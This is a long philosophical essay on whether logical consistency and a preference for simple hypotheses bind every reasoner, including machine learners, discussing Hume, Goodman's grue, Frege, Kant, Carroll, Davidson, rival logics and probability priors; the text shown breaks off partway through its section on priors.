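# Whether logic and the preference for simplicity are necessary to reasoning, and whether artificial minds would share them

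## The question and the terms it needs

People reason by rules that observation alone does not teach them. They avoid contradicting themselves, they expect the future to resemble the past in certain respects, and they usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. Philosophers have long disputed whether every reasoner must follow such rules, or whether humans merely happen to follow them because of their history. Machines that learn from data have a different history, so researchers can now study part of this question by experimenting on them.

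A number series shows where the difficulty lies. Someone reads 2, 4, 6, 8 and has to supply the next number. Nearly everyone writes 10, because the rule seems to be "add two", or in symbols 2n for the nth number. But consider this rule:

2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

It also yields 2, 4, 6, 8, because one of the brackets is zero for each of the first four values of n, so the added term is zero too. At n = 5 the brackets multiply to 24, the added term is 32, and the fifth number is 42. Replacing 4/3 with another constant can make the fifth number anything, so infinitely many rules fit the first four numbers perfectly and disagree about the fifth.

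Whoever writes 10 has therefore used something besides the four numbers. Both 10 and 42 continue a pattern, since 42 fits the polynomial. People who choose 10 think 2n is the better pattern to continue, and if pressed they usually say that it is simpler. Must every mind share that preference in order to reason, or at least to reason well, or could a competent reasoner write 42?

### Norms, biases and priors

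An epistemic norm is a rule about what one ought to believe, or how to change one's beliefs, given the evidence. One example is "do not believe both a statement and its denial." A more controversial one is "of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, believe the simpler."

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. The term describes what the learner does, whether or not it should, and implies no criticism. The definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, counted as bias any basis for such a choice "other than strict consistency with the instances". The LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* gives the example of a sun that has risen every day for a billion days. It is logically possible that the laws of physics will lapse tonight, so a learner that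 expects a sunrise tomorrow has a bias. A learner with no bias could draw no conclusion from any data, a point that the no-free-lunch theorem of learning theory later made exact.

We can express a bias as a prior, the probability that a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Suppose someone, before seeing any numbers, thinks 2n six hundred times as probable as the polynomial above. Both rules predict 2, 4, 6, 8 with certainty, so seeing those four numbers raises the probability of both by the same factor. The ratio stays at 600 to 1, and only the fifth number can change it. Someone who instead starts out thinking the polynomial six hundred times as probable will expect 42 rather than 10, without having miscalculated.

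The difference between a bias and a norm matters for machines. An experimenter can measure a neural network's bias by recording which number it produces after 8. It takes further evidence to show that the network follows a norm, meaning that it treats some answers as mistakes and corrects them. Human beings often break norms that they hold. For example, they contradict themselves, then take something back when a listener points out the contradiction.

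### Hume's problem and Goodman's

The number series is a small example of the problem of induction. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume asked how people get from "bread of this appearance has nourished me" to "the next loaf of this appearance will nourish me". The step presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume recognised only two kinds of argument that could support this principle. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, establishes something that cannot be denied without contradiction. But we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. Hume could conceive of something that fell from the clouds and looked just like snow, but tasted of salt or felt like fire. A probable argument,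 which draws on experience, would have to rely on the fact that unobserved cases have so far turned out to resemble observed ones. Concluding that they will go on doing so assumes the very principle in question. Hume concluded that people make the step by custom rather than by reasoning. After meeting flame and heat together often enough, the mind expects heat at the sight of flame, and cannot help it.

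Even if we grant Hume's principle, we still have to say in which respects the future will resemble the past, since it does not do so in all of them (Henderson mentions a person who has been under forty on every birthday so far). The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented predicate. Choose a date, say 1 January 2100. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Now suppose jewellers examine ten thousand emeralds before 2100 and find that all of them are green. All of them are then also grue. The inference "all observed emeralds have this property, so all emeralds have it" therefore supports two conclusions, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. These conflict over any emerald not examined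 before 2100, which would be green according to the first and blue according to the second. The definition is often misread as requiring emeralds to change colour on the chosen date. Chow, who has collected Goodman's exact wordings, quotes him against this misreading: in a world where all emeralds are grue, people just happen to find the green ones first.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date hidden in its definition, only because English speakers start with "green" and "blue". Suppose we also call a thing "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is green and no one does. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The definitions are symmetrical, so their form gives no reason to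 prefer either pair of words. People who project "green" bring a bias to the stones, just as they bring one to 2, 4, 6, 8.

### What "simple" means

Simplicity is the usual reason for rejecting both the polynomial and grue, but the word refers to several largely unrelated properties.

Simplicity sometimes means having few entities or causes, as in Newton's first rule of reasoning, that one should admit no more causes of natural things than are true and sufficient to explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* reserves the word "parsimony" for this sense, and points out that the count usually concerns kinds of thing and so depends on how one divides the world into kinds. For example, the count may depend on whether a new particle that is only a new arrangement of known particles is a new kind of thing.

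Sometimes simplicity means a short description. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of symbols needed to state it in a given language. In ordinary algebra, 2n is much shorter than the polynomial. The choice of language matters because, as the speaker of grue and bleen shows, changing the primitive words can reverse which of two hypotheses is shorter.

Simplicity sometimes means, particularly in statistics, having little flexibility to fit different data. This is a property of a family of hypotheses. Straight lines, a + bn, have two adjustable numbers, and most sets of five points lie on none of them. Fourth-degree polynomials have five adjustable numbers, so whatever the values at n = 1 to 5, one of these polynomials passes through all five points. If four numbers lie on a straight line, that is some evidence for the line. But any four numbers lie on some fourth-degree polynomial,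 so the fact that they do isn't evidence for anything.

A hypothesis can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. Astronomers who posited Neptune before anyone had seen it added an entity to keep the laws of celestial mechanics short. A short formula can also be very flexible. The formula y = sin(ax) has only one adjustable number, yet for almost any set of points with heights between −1 and 1, some value of a brings the curve as close to all of them as one likes. So the claim that people or machines prefer simple hypotheses has little content until someone specifies which sense of "simple" is meant and, for description length, which language is used.

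### Necessary, justified, inherited

"Any mind must reason this way" is similarly loose, and at least three claims hide in it.

- A norm is **constitutively necessary** if a being that lacked it would not count as thinking at all. The usual candidate is the avoidance of contradiction.
- A norm is **instrumentally necessary** if no learner can reach a stated goal, such as low error, without it. The goal belongs to the claim, and a norm may be indispensable for one goal and idle for another.
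- A norm is **contingent** if a competent reasoner could lack it, and people have it because of their history or their world.

The counterinductivist, an imaginary character from the literature on induction, helps to distinguish these kinds of necessity. This person concludes from a long run of nourishing loaves that the next loaf will not nourish. The counterinductivist seems to be thinking, though badly, which suggests that ordinary induction is not constitutively necessary. It may still be instrumentally necessary for goals such as choosing nourishing food.

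Arguments on this subject often establish a weaker claim than they appear to. According to Henderson, the philosopher P. F. Strawson held that counting many and varied favourable instances as strong evidence is part of what "being reasonable" means. If he was right about the word, the counterinductivist is unreasonable, but it does not follow that the counterinductivist is not thinking. Nor does it follow that the counterinductivist will predict badly, because Strawson took the future success of induction to be a contingent matter of fact.

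Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction falls short in another place, because it shows that his rule is sufficient for its goal but not that it is necessary. His rule was to project the observed frequency, so if 80 loaves in 100 have nourished, we should expect about 80 per cent to do so in the long run. He argued that if the frequency approaches a limit as observations accumulate, the rule's estimates will eventually come and stay as close to that limit as we like. This is true, but it is also true of any rule that adds a correction to the observed frequency, provided that the correction shrinks to zero. After a hundred loaves, such a rule may still predict almost anything. Showing that a rule is necessary requires a stricter goal. Formal learning theorists have set one by asking for a method that reaches the truth as quickly as possible and with the fewest changes of mind. On Henderson's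 account, Oliver Schulte proved in 1999 that a preference for simpler hypotheses is the only method that meets this standard. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *Occam's Razor* (2016), regards this line of defence as nearly the only one he knows that neither begs the question nor assumes a great deal about the world, though he finds its definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling so far.

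Whether a norm is necessary is a separate question from whether it is justified. Hume thought that people cannot stop expecting like effects from like causes, but that no argument justifies this expectation. Even if people cannot help following a rule, other minds might not follow it. Reichenbach, conversely, gave a reason for following a rule that is not necessary, since many other rules would serve his goal equally well. Passing its own test does little to justify a rule. Induction passes because it has mostly worked and so, by induction, will go on working, but counterinduction also passes, since its past failures are counterinductive grounds for expecting it to mostly succeed from now on.

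The preference for simplicity can rest on the strong claim that the simpler theory is more worthy of belief, or on the weaker claim that it is the better one to adopt as a working theory. Quick convergence on the truth supports the weaker claim, but it doesn't show that the simplest theory now available is likely to be true. Shalizi considers any general hope that the simplest available theory is likely to be true "flat-out contradicted by experience".

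Where a norm came from is a third question. Even if natural selection gave people their aversion to contradiction, that would not show whether thinking requires it. The aversion may have evolved because nothing can think without it, or because it happened to help people's ancestors in the circumstances they lived in.

### Four positions and what they predict for machines

On the Kantian and Fregean view, certain norms are conditions of having experience or thoughts at all. Immanuel Kant argued that experience is possible only through concepts such as cause. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, held that the laws of logic bind anything that makes judgements, so "logical aliens" who reasoned by contrary laws would be in error if they were thinking at all. On the evolutionary view, people have their norms because natural selection favoured ancestors who had them. On the means-ends view,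 a norm is worth following because it helps achieve some goal. Daniel Steel, in an abstract on PhilPapers, accordingly calls the principle of induction a "contingent normative statement", neither a truth of logic nor a plain matter of fact. John Norton, Samir Okasha and Elliott Sober hold that only local facts justify an induction, so there is no universal principle of uniformity or simplicity to defend.

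If local facts justify induction, the belief that the next emerald will be green is justified by mineral chemistry. Traces of chromium or vanadium make the mineral beryl green, whenever someone examines it. But chemistry rests on other inductions, which rest on other facts, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly. Sober is less hopeful and thinks Hume's sceptical conclusion more or less survives. The reasoner may also still need general rules, since someone who revises probabilities by a fixed formula applies the same formula to emeralds and to bread.

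One person can consistently hold both the evolutionary view, which concerns where norms came from, and the means-ends view, which concerns what justifies them. But they lead to different expectations about an artificial learner.

A Kantian or a Fregean should expect any machine that really reasons to respect logic, and will say of an apparent exception that it is not reasoning or that its observers have misread it. This makes the view hard to refute by experiment. If human norms come only from natural selection, a machine without ancestors has no particular reason to share them unless its designers, data or training put them there. A means-ends theorist should expect machines with the same goal and the same sort of problem to converge on whatever norms the goal requires. Where many methods would work, the machines may differ, as they do after a hundred of Reichenbach's loaves. If only local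 facts matter, one should expect machines and people to agree on the subjects where they have learned from the same facts. A machine that learned from a simulated world in which stones first examined after a certain date really are blue would be right to project "grue" in that world.

A language model that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is consistent with all of these expectations, because it learned from text written by people who continue the sequence the same way. Telling the expectations apart requires arguments and theorems that cover all possible learners, or machines whose data and construction differ from those of humans in known ways.

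## Arguments that nothing could think without logic

Of the norms that people reason by, the avoidance of contradiction has the best claim to bind every possible thinker, and the usual argument for it uses no facts about human beings. To judge that a gate is locked is to rule out that it is unlocked. Suppose a porter says that the gate is locked, adds that it is unlocked, and answers every other question in the same way, without ever taking one statement as a reason to withdraw another. He has told his visitors nothing about the gate. If his mind works as his speech does, he has no opinion about it either, since no state of the gate would surprise him. The argument has four steps:

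1. To judge that p is to take a side on whether p, and so to rule something out, normally not-p.
2. A being that ruled out nothing would take no side on anything.
3. Such a being would therefore judge nothing.
4. So anything that judges treats some contents as excluding others.

This conclusion is modest. It allows a thinker to contradict itself often, and it does not single out any one system of logic. It also applies only to thought with propositional content, meaning content that could be true or false. Leech (2015), in *Logic and the Laws of Thought*, sets the same limit, which excludes such things as trying to remember a melody. Much of the dispute about whether thought requires logic comes from stronger versions of the claim.

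### Kant's version

Descartes denied that logic binds every mind. According to *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991), he held that God could have made contradictory statements true together, but gave human beings minds that cannot conceive of it. Descartes wrote that we can know God had this power without grasping how, just as we can touch a mountain but not put our arms around it. On this view, the necessity of logic is a fact about how our minds are made.

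Kant replied that if our basic principles were only dispositions that a creator had planted in us, all we could say for them would be that we cannot help thinking this way, which is what a sceptic hopes to hear. He was defending concepts such as cause, but Conant extends the point to logic. The reply doesn't depend on where the dispositions came from, so it applies equally to natural selection. Kant held that no understanding, human or otherwise, can operate at all without the rules of logic. Bruno's *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us* quotes him as saying that whatever conflicts with the principle of contradiction is "nothing (not even a thought)".

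Kant also said that logic concerns how we ought to think, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. A rule can guide people only if they could break it. If a contradictory thought is not a thought at all, nobody can think anything that breaks the rule against contradiction.

Leech deals with this by distinguishing three ways in which a law can apply to an activity such as inferring. If the law is purely constitutive, whatever fails to conform to it is not inferring, and if it is purely normative, whatever fails to conform is inferring badly. She proposes a law that is both constitutive and normative. An activity then counts as inferring only if the law is a standard for it, so that conforming makes it right and not conforming makes it wrong. She rejects the purely constitutive reading because people often contradict themselves and then correct the mistake. Someone who notices that two beliefs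 conflict, and drops one of them, has reasoned from one thought to another. If the contradictory belief had not been a thought, there would have been nothing to reason about, and its disappearance would have been a mere causal event. This seems decisive against the strictest form of the constitutive claim.

### Frege's logical aliens

In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Gottlob Frege argued against psychologistic logicians, who took the laws of logic to be generalisations about how people think. He asked them to imagine beings whose laws of thought contradict ours and often lead to opposite results in practice. Such beings might deny that a thing is identical with itself. The psychologistic logician can only report that one set of laws holds for these beings and another for us, but Frege called this a "hitherto unknown kind of madness".

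Conant reconstructs the argument behind the remark as a dilemma. Once we have met the aliens, we naturally ask who is right. If the psychologistic logician says that their judgements conflict with ours, he is using a notion of conflict that is not psychological, since two judgements conflict when they cannot both be true. If he says only that the aliens differ from us, they disagree with us no more than one cow's moo disagrees with another's, and he has given no reason to think that their noises express thoughts. So he cannot describe beings that both think and reason by laws wholly opposed to ours.

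Conant takes the argument a step further. If the phrase "illogical thought" has no sense, then the sentence "illogical thought is impossible" has none either, because there is nothing for it to deny. On his reading, Frege's argument undermines its own conclusion, and Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded in the *Tractatus* that nobody had succeeded in asking a question. Spinelli's *The Logical Alien*, a review of a 2020 volume in which Conant replies to eight critics of his essay, argues that this last step assumes that to grasp a thought one must grasp both what would make it true and what would make it false. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, did not share that assumption. He distinguished a meaningless jumble of words, such as "but or home", from an absurdity such as "round square", which we understand well enough to explain why nothing could be one. Husserl seems to be right. Mathematicians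 routinely reason about impossible things. For example, a proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction starts by supposing that it is one and works out what would follow. We can therefore ask whether logical aliens are possible, and "no" is an intelligible answer.

Whether Frege himself gave that answer is less clear. Willert (2024) surveys the interpretations in *Do Logical Aliens Think?* At one end, on his account, Conant and David Cerbone read Frege as holding that nothing that breaks the laws of logic is thinking. At the other, Gordon Baker, Peter Hacker and Dirk Greimann take the aliens to be thinkers, though terrible ones. Greimann points out that Frege credits the aliens with "laws of thought", which presupposes that they think. Frege also wrote that our inability to reject a logical law does not stop us from supposing that there are beings who do reject it, only from supposing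 that they are right to do so.

On the other side, Frege wrote that anyone who judges has to acknowledge a law such as identity, since rejecting it would confuse our thinking and eventually make us "abandon judgement altogether". But he immediately added, "I neither want to dispute nor to endorse this opinion". Willert argues that this disclaimer covers only Frege's remark that our nature and circumstances force us to judge. That may be right, but the disclaimer follows the whole sentence, and Willert grants that the passage is ambiguous, so we probably cannot tell from the text how much Frege meant it to cover.

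Willert's own proposal, which is more useful than the exegesis, is that an agent can think only if it is sensitive to the basic logical laws and acknowledges their authority. He compares this with chess. A player who moves a knight to the wrong square through inattention is still playing chess, but someone who sees nothing wrong with such moves, even when told the rules, is not. On this view, thinkers can make logical mistakes, but the aliens do not count as thinking because they reject the laws on principle. Willert adds that an alien might grasp the contents "it is raining" and "it is not raining" without being able to judge either.

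His condition may be too strict. A dog that gives up looking behind one door and tries the other seems to have ruled out the first, though no one could get it to acknowledge a logical law. Leech's condition is weaker, perhaps too weak, because a being could break every logical law and still count as a thinker so long as the laws were the right standard for judging it. Which beings count as aliens, and whether those aliens think, therefore depend on what "constitutive" is taken to mean.

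### Carroll's tortoise

The four-step argument concerns incompatibility. The best-known argument that a thinker also needs inference comes from an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise grants Achilles two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but does not yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees but still does not draw the conclusion, because it now wants a reason for moving from the three premises to the conclusion. When Achilles offers a fourth premise as that reason, the tortoise asks for a fifth.

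Nobody can acquire the ability to infer just by accepting more statements. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without first consulting a premise that permits the step. Likewise, a computer can store the sentence "from p and if p then q, conclude q" and derive nothing, unless some circuit or program applies the rule.

Saul Kripke turned the regress into what philosophers now call the adoption problem. Suppose a man has never inferred a particular case from a general statement. He believes that everyone in the village owns a boat, but he does not conclude that the village baker owns one. We tell him that every general statement implies each of its instances. This rule is itself a general statement, so he would need the ability he lacks to apply it to the statement about boats. As Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) report the problem, people can adopt a new rule only if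 they can already infer with it, and then they don't need to adopt it. They argue that the problem does not arise for every rule. A reasoner who can already apply general statements and conditionals could learn the rule "from p and q, conclude q and p" by being told it. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Camillo Fiore gives the standard cases as universal instantiation, which is the rule the man lacks, and modus ponens, the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q".

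So a thinker must have some inferential abilities before any explicit instruction, whether they are innate, acquired by habit or built in. But the regress does not show that these abilities must be valid. A creature built to infer "p" from "if p then q" and "q" would also draw its conclusion without waiting for another premise, and the conclusion would often be false. We need a different argument to rule out a mind that reasoned entirely by fallacies.

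### Charity in interpretation

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker cries "Gavagai!" The linguist could translate this as "there goes a rabbit" or "there go some undetached rabbit parts", and Quine thought that the speakers' behaviour would never settle which is correct. But according to Leech, Quine held, at least in his later work, that if a translation has the speakers denying a logical truth, that is strong evidence that the translation is wrong. Suppose the linguist has translated "ka" as "not", and then on every wet day hears people say "it is raining and ka it is raining". It is much more likely that "ka" means "really" than that the whole population believes a contradiction.

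Donald Davidson generalised this into what is usually called the principle of charity. We work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, from the same behaviour. If we could attribute any beliefs to them, however incoherent, we could make any translation fit. An interpreter therefore has to find speakers mostly consistent, and mostly right about their surroundings, to find that they have beliefs at all. This rules out a mind that reasons only by fallacies, because nothing in its behaviour would be evidence that a given state was the belief that it is raining rather than the belief that it is not.

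One may object that charity limits only what interpreters can discover, and that the aliens might have thoughts we could never recognise. Davidson answered that there is nothing more to belief and meaning than what a fully informed interpreter could find out. If he is right, beings whom no one could interpret as thinking do not think. But this is a large claim about the nature of mind, and someone who rejects it can accept everything about the linguist's predicament and still hold that logical aliens are possible. Without it, charity shows only that we could never have good evidence of having met one. That conclusion is weaker than Kant's, though most people who want to know whether a strange animal or machine could reason against logic will find it nearly as interesting.

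### A truth that nobody could rationally give up

Hilary Putnam argued in 1978 that there is at least one truth it could never be rational to abandon. His example was a very weak version of the principle of contradiction, that not every statement is both true and false. Leech discusses it as "not every statement is true". The two versions are equivalent if a statement is false whenever its negation is true, because if every statement were true, every negation would be true too, and so every statement would also be false.

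In Leech's version of the argument, someone tries to doubt the principle that not every statement is true by supposing that the principle is not true. But then at least one statement, the principle itself, is not true. It follows that not every statement is true, which is the principle they were trying to doubt.

She does not offer this as a proof, and it would fail as one. The reasoning uses rules about "every" and "some", so a sceptic could question those instead. It also would not move somebody who really did believe every statement, because that person would accept both the conclusion and its denial. We can object to such a believer, as to the porter, that he has ruled out nothing. The argument does explain why no one could *reason* their way out of the principle. Putnam allowed, as Conant quotes him, that some causal process might lead us to give up the laws of logic, and denied only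 that a rational argument could. A head injury might be such a process. Putnam later changed his mind again, and held that we cannot make clear sense of the question whether such a principle could be revised.

Bob Hale tried to find out what else has this protection. A rule of inference is general, since it covers all premises of a certain form, and conditional, since it permits a conclusion if one has the premises. Anyone who reasons about whether a rule is sound must therefore already reason with "all" and "if", and Hale concluded that the rules for these words belong to a minimal toolkit that no one can use reasoning to doubt. He admitted that this does not strictly follow. Every inquiry into a rule relies on some other rule, but the inquiries may not all rely on the same one, just as everyone may love someone without everyone loving the same person.

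Leech fills the gap with an argument from Ian McFetridge. If every rule failed under some supposition, and we did not know which, then anything we supposed for the sake of argument might be the supposition under which our rule fails, and hypothetical reasoning would be worthless. A sceptic may say that we can trust a rule until it is shown to fail. Hale replied that showing this requires reasoning with other rules, which are equally open to suspicion, so we could always blame them instead. This is a good argument against suspecting all the rules together, but a less good one against suspecting each in turn, as engineers do when they check a set of instruments against one another. In any case, it covers only beings that examine their own rules, which many thinkers never do.

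### What follows and what to believe

Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), objected that logic is not a theory of reasoning. Suppose a woman believes that if the shop is open its lamp is lit, and that the shop is open. These beliefs imply that the lamp is lit, but she looks and sees that it is dark. The validity of modus ponens does not mean she should believe the lamp is lit. She should probably give up one of her premises, and logic does not determine which. She also should not try to believe everything her beliefs imply. "The shop is open" implies that the shop is open or it is raining, that the shop is open or it is snowing, and so on without end, and storing all these consequences would leave little room in memory for other beliefs.

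Harman went further and accepted that inconsistency can be reasonable. The philosopher D. C. Makinson had described an author who believes each statement in his book because he has checked it, but also believes that at least one is wrong because books tend to contain errors. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet it would be unreasonable for him to drop any of them.

These cases refute the rules "believe whatever follows from your beliefs" and "never hold beliefs that cannot all be true". But the woman has a reason to change her beliefs only because she treats "the lamp is dark" as incompatible with her two other beliefs taken together. The author, too, rules out the denial of each statement as he makes it. He tolerates a conflict among statements spread over several hundred pages, none of which is obviously the mistaken one. So the constitutive argument survives Harman's objection, so long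 as its defender claims only that a thinker must respond to some incompatibilities, not that all its beliefs must be consistent.

Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (also 1986), reached a similar position by asking what a finite creature could do. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to go through every combination of true and false for the simple statements in it, looking for one that makes all the beliefs true. A hundred independent statements have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and a machine checking a billion per second would need about forty trillion years to go through them. Humans would therefore be unable to think if thinking required full consistency.

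Cherniak still held that a thinker must make *some* of the appropriate inferences and remove *some* of the inconsistencies. A creature that never removed an inconsistency or drew a useful conclusion would have no beliefs, he argued, because to say what someone believes is to say something about what they will infer and do. This requirement is vague. Willert makes the same complaint about John Searle's related idea that to play a game one must act in accordance with a large subset of its rules, since it leaves open which rules and how many. But the vagueness may belong to the subject. We cannot say exactly how many grammatical mistakes turn bad English into something that is not English, though there are clear cases of both.

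### Rival logics

The disagreement between classical and intuitionist mathematicians is a further reason for caution about *which* logic a thinker must have. Intuitionists reject the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or has a true negation. For example, they don't accept that the digits of pi either contain a thousand sevens in a row or do not, unless someone has a method for deciding it. Spinelli observes that no one in either camp seriously thinks the other has stopped thinking logically. The two logics are closely related, and both keep the principle of contradiction.

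Graham Priest is a harder case, because he gives up even that. He holds that some contradictions are true. His main example is the sentence "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true, and not true if it is. In classical logic, any contradiction implies every statement, a result logicians call explosion. From "p" we may infer "p or q", for any q, and from "p or q" and "not-p" we may infer "q". Priest avoids explosion by rejecting the last inference as a general rule. If p is both true and false, then "p or q" and "not-p" are both true, even if q is false.

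Priest plainly thinks, and he accepts some contradictions, so a thinker can accept a contradiction. He is also a counterexample to any version of the four-step argument which holds that judging p *always* means ruling out not-p, because he judges the paradoxical sentence true without ruling out its negation. But he does not accept every contradiction. He rejects the claim that he is a fried egg, and he blocks explosion because he does not want to be committed to everything. He therefore satisfies the weaker conclusion that a thinker must rule out something. Putnam's principle also survives, since Priest accepts and argues that "not every statement is true".

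Putnam had earlier proposed the most ambitious revision, claiming in "Is Logic Empirical?" (1968) that quantum mechanics gives us reason to replace classical logic, much as relativity gave us reason to replace Euclid's geometry. He was impressed that the change in geometry had once seemed unthinkable. People had found it inconceivable that a traveller who kept going straight could return to the start, but physicists later took seriously a space in which this happens.

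The law he wanted to drop is distribution, by which "p and (q or r)" implies "(p and q) or (p and r)". Electrons have a property called spin, and measuring it along any axis gives either up or down. Let p be "the spin is up along the vertical axis", q be "the spin is up along the horizontal axis", and r be "the spin is down along the horizontal axis". In quantum logic "q or r" is true of every electron, so when p is true, "p and (q or r)" is true too. But no electron has a definite spin along both axes at once, so neither "p and q" nor "p and r" is ever true, and "(p and q) or (p and r)" is false.

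Most critics have attacked the idea that we can revise logic as we revise a theory. Kripke, in an abstract on PhilArchive, calls it untenable that we can "adopt" a logic and test it like a scientific theory, and says that Putnam's proposal was not really coherent. Leech sets out a related regress argument, due to Hale and others, against Quine's view that experience may lead us to revise any belief. Suppose a theory, together with our logic, yields a prediction that fails. We can revise the theory, the logic or our report of the observation, and we choose by comparing the drawbacks of each. This comparison assumes that the theory and logic yield that prediction, but on Quine's view we may revise that claim too. To weigh the drawbacks of revising it, we must rely on another claim of the same kind, and so on, so we never reach a choice. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption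 Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, also argue from the role of reasoning in revising theories. They conclude that the empirical view of logic cannot hold in full generality.

The qualification "in full generality" is important because these arguments count against treating all of logic as revisable, but leave room for revising part of it with the help of the rest. Some Oxford philosophers, persuaded by Michael Dummett's arguments, apparently switched to intuitionistic logic. That is not so puzzling, because the adoption problem is about acquiring a rule, and they only had to stop relying on one. Drozdowska (2024), in *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*, grants much of what Dummett and Kripke said against Putnam, but maintains that an empirical discovery about quantum propositions can still bear on whether a law such as distribution is adequate. Whether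 or not she is right about physics, quantum logic keeps the principle of contradiction, and Putnam argued for the change by drawing conclusions from premises.

### How much logic survives

A thinker must treat some contents as excluding others, must make some inferences without relying on a further premise that they are valid, and must get enough simple cases right for its states to count as beliefs about one thing rather than another. It can do without excluded middle, distribution, explosion and the ban on ever accepting a contradiction. If a machine makes judgements at all, the same requirements apply to it, however it was built. The argument cannot establish that a given machine makes judgements, because a program, like a book of logic, may contain only consistent sentences and have no beliefs.

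The surviving requirements do not favour simple hypotheses. Imagine a jeweller who has seen only green emeralds and concludes that all emeralds are grue, in Goodman's sense, meaning green if examined before 2100 and blue otherwise. Her beliefs are consistent, because a world could be like that. She also reasons well from them. Told that a mine will stay sealed until 2100, she uses universal instantiation and modus ponens to infer that its emeralds are grue, that nobody will examine them before then, and that they are therefore blue. She rules out that they are green, retracts a claim if someone catches her in a contradiction, and agrees that not every statement is true.

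The jeweller would give an interpreter little trouble, because she does not deny logic and she agrees with her neighbours about every emerald anyone has looked at. Leech notes that translators are willing to attribute strange views of what the world contains, such as a belief in rabbit parts but not rabbits, and become suspicious only when a translation has people denying logic.

A follower of Davidson might reply that charity has to extend to induction. A being that expected everything to change in some such way tomorrow, even the floor under its feet and the meanings of its own words, might act so oddly that we could not interpret its behaviour as expressing any beliefs. Perhaps thinkers do need some expectations that we can make sense of. But that would require only some stability in what a thinker expects, not a rule to prefer whichever hypothesis is shorter or has fewer adjustable numbers.

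Kant thought that logic succeeds because it ignores all differences between the objects of thought, and that for the same reason it cannot be used to detect errors of content. On his view, agreement with logic is only a negative condition of truth, meaning that a belief must meet it to be true but can meet it and still be false. The jeweller who expects blue stones in the sealed mine meets this condition, and so does a colleague who expects green ones.

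## Whether probability theory forces a preference for simple hypotheses

The jeweller who concludes that all emeralds are grue breaks no law of logic, but probability theory adds rules for degrees of belief. If exactly one of several alternatives must be true, their probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who learns a fact should drop the alternatives it excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1 again. A reasoner who follows these rules is coherent. If coherence required a preference for simple hypotheses, every reasoner who used probabilities correctly would share that preference, whatever its history.

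In small cases coherence plainly requires no such thing. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, considers a world with only two emeralds, each of them green or blue. Three people might start with these priors:

| Possibility | Even prior | Favours one colour | Favours a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First green, second blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| First blue, second green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
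| Both blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| *Probability that the second is green, once the first proves green* | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The probabilities in each prior add up to 1. With the even prior, the color of the first emerald gives no information about the color of the second. The last prior comes from treating "both are grue" and "both are bleen" as the simple hypotheses, where grue means green if examined first and blue if examined second, and bleen means the reverse. Many philosophers accept that probability theory gives no further reason to choose among these priors. On their view, rationality requires coherence and correct updating but leaves the prior open. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this the Bayesian establishment view and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage.

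There are nevertheless arguments that a preference for simplicity comes out of the mathematics once we consider more than two emeralds.

### Counting hypotheses

At most 1,000 rival hypotheses can each have a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, because the probabilities of 1,001 such hypotheses would add up to more than 1. In general, at most 1/ε rival hypotheses can each have a probability above ε. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, and we measure each by the length of its shortest statement in some language, in bits (binary digits), then there is no limit to how long they get, because only finitely many have any given length. Only finitely many have a probability above ε, so beyond some length every hypothesis has a probability of ε or less. This is true however small ε is, so the probabilities must approach zero as hypotheses get longer.

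Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, claimed in his online essays that some possible minds would have anti-Occamian priors, meaning that they would think simpler theories less likely to be correct. Such minds could defend their prior by citing its past failures, as the counterinductivist does. Some readers replied that the counting argument makes such minds impossible.

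Probability theory does rule out the most extreme preference for complexity, in which every hypothesis is less probable than every longer one. Each hypothesis would then have infinitely many more probable alternatives. Because the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than one, every hypothesis would have probability zero.

But a prior can favour longer hypotheses over any finite range of lengths. For example, it could divide 99 per cent of the probability among all hypotheses of up to 1,000 bits in proportion to their length, so that a 200-bit hypothesis gets a fifth of what a 1,000-bit one gets. It could spread the remaining 1 per cent over the infinitely many longer hypotheses, in amounts that start small and keep falling. This prior is coherent and consistent with the counting argument, but it favours longer hypotheses over shorter ones all the way up to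 1,000 bits.

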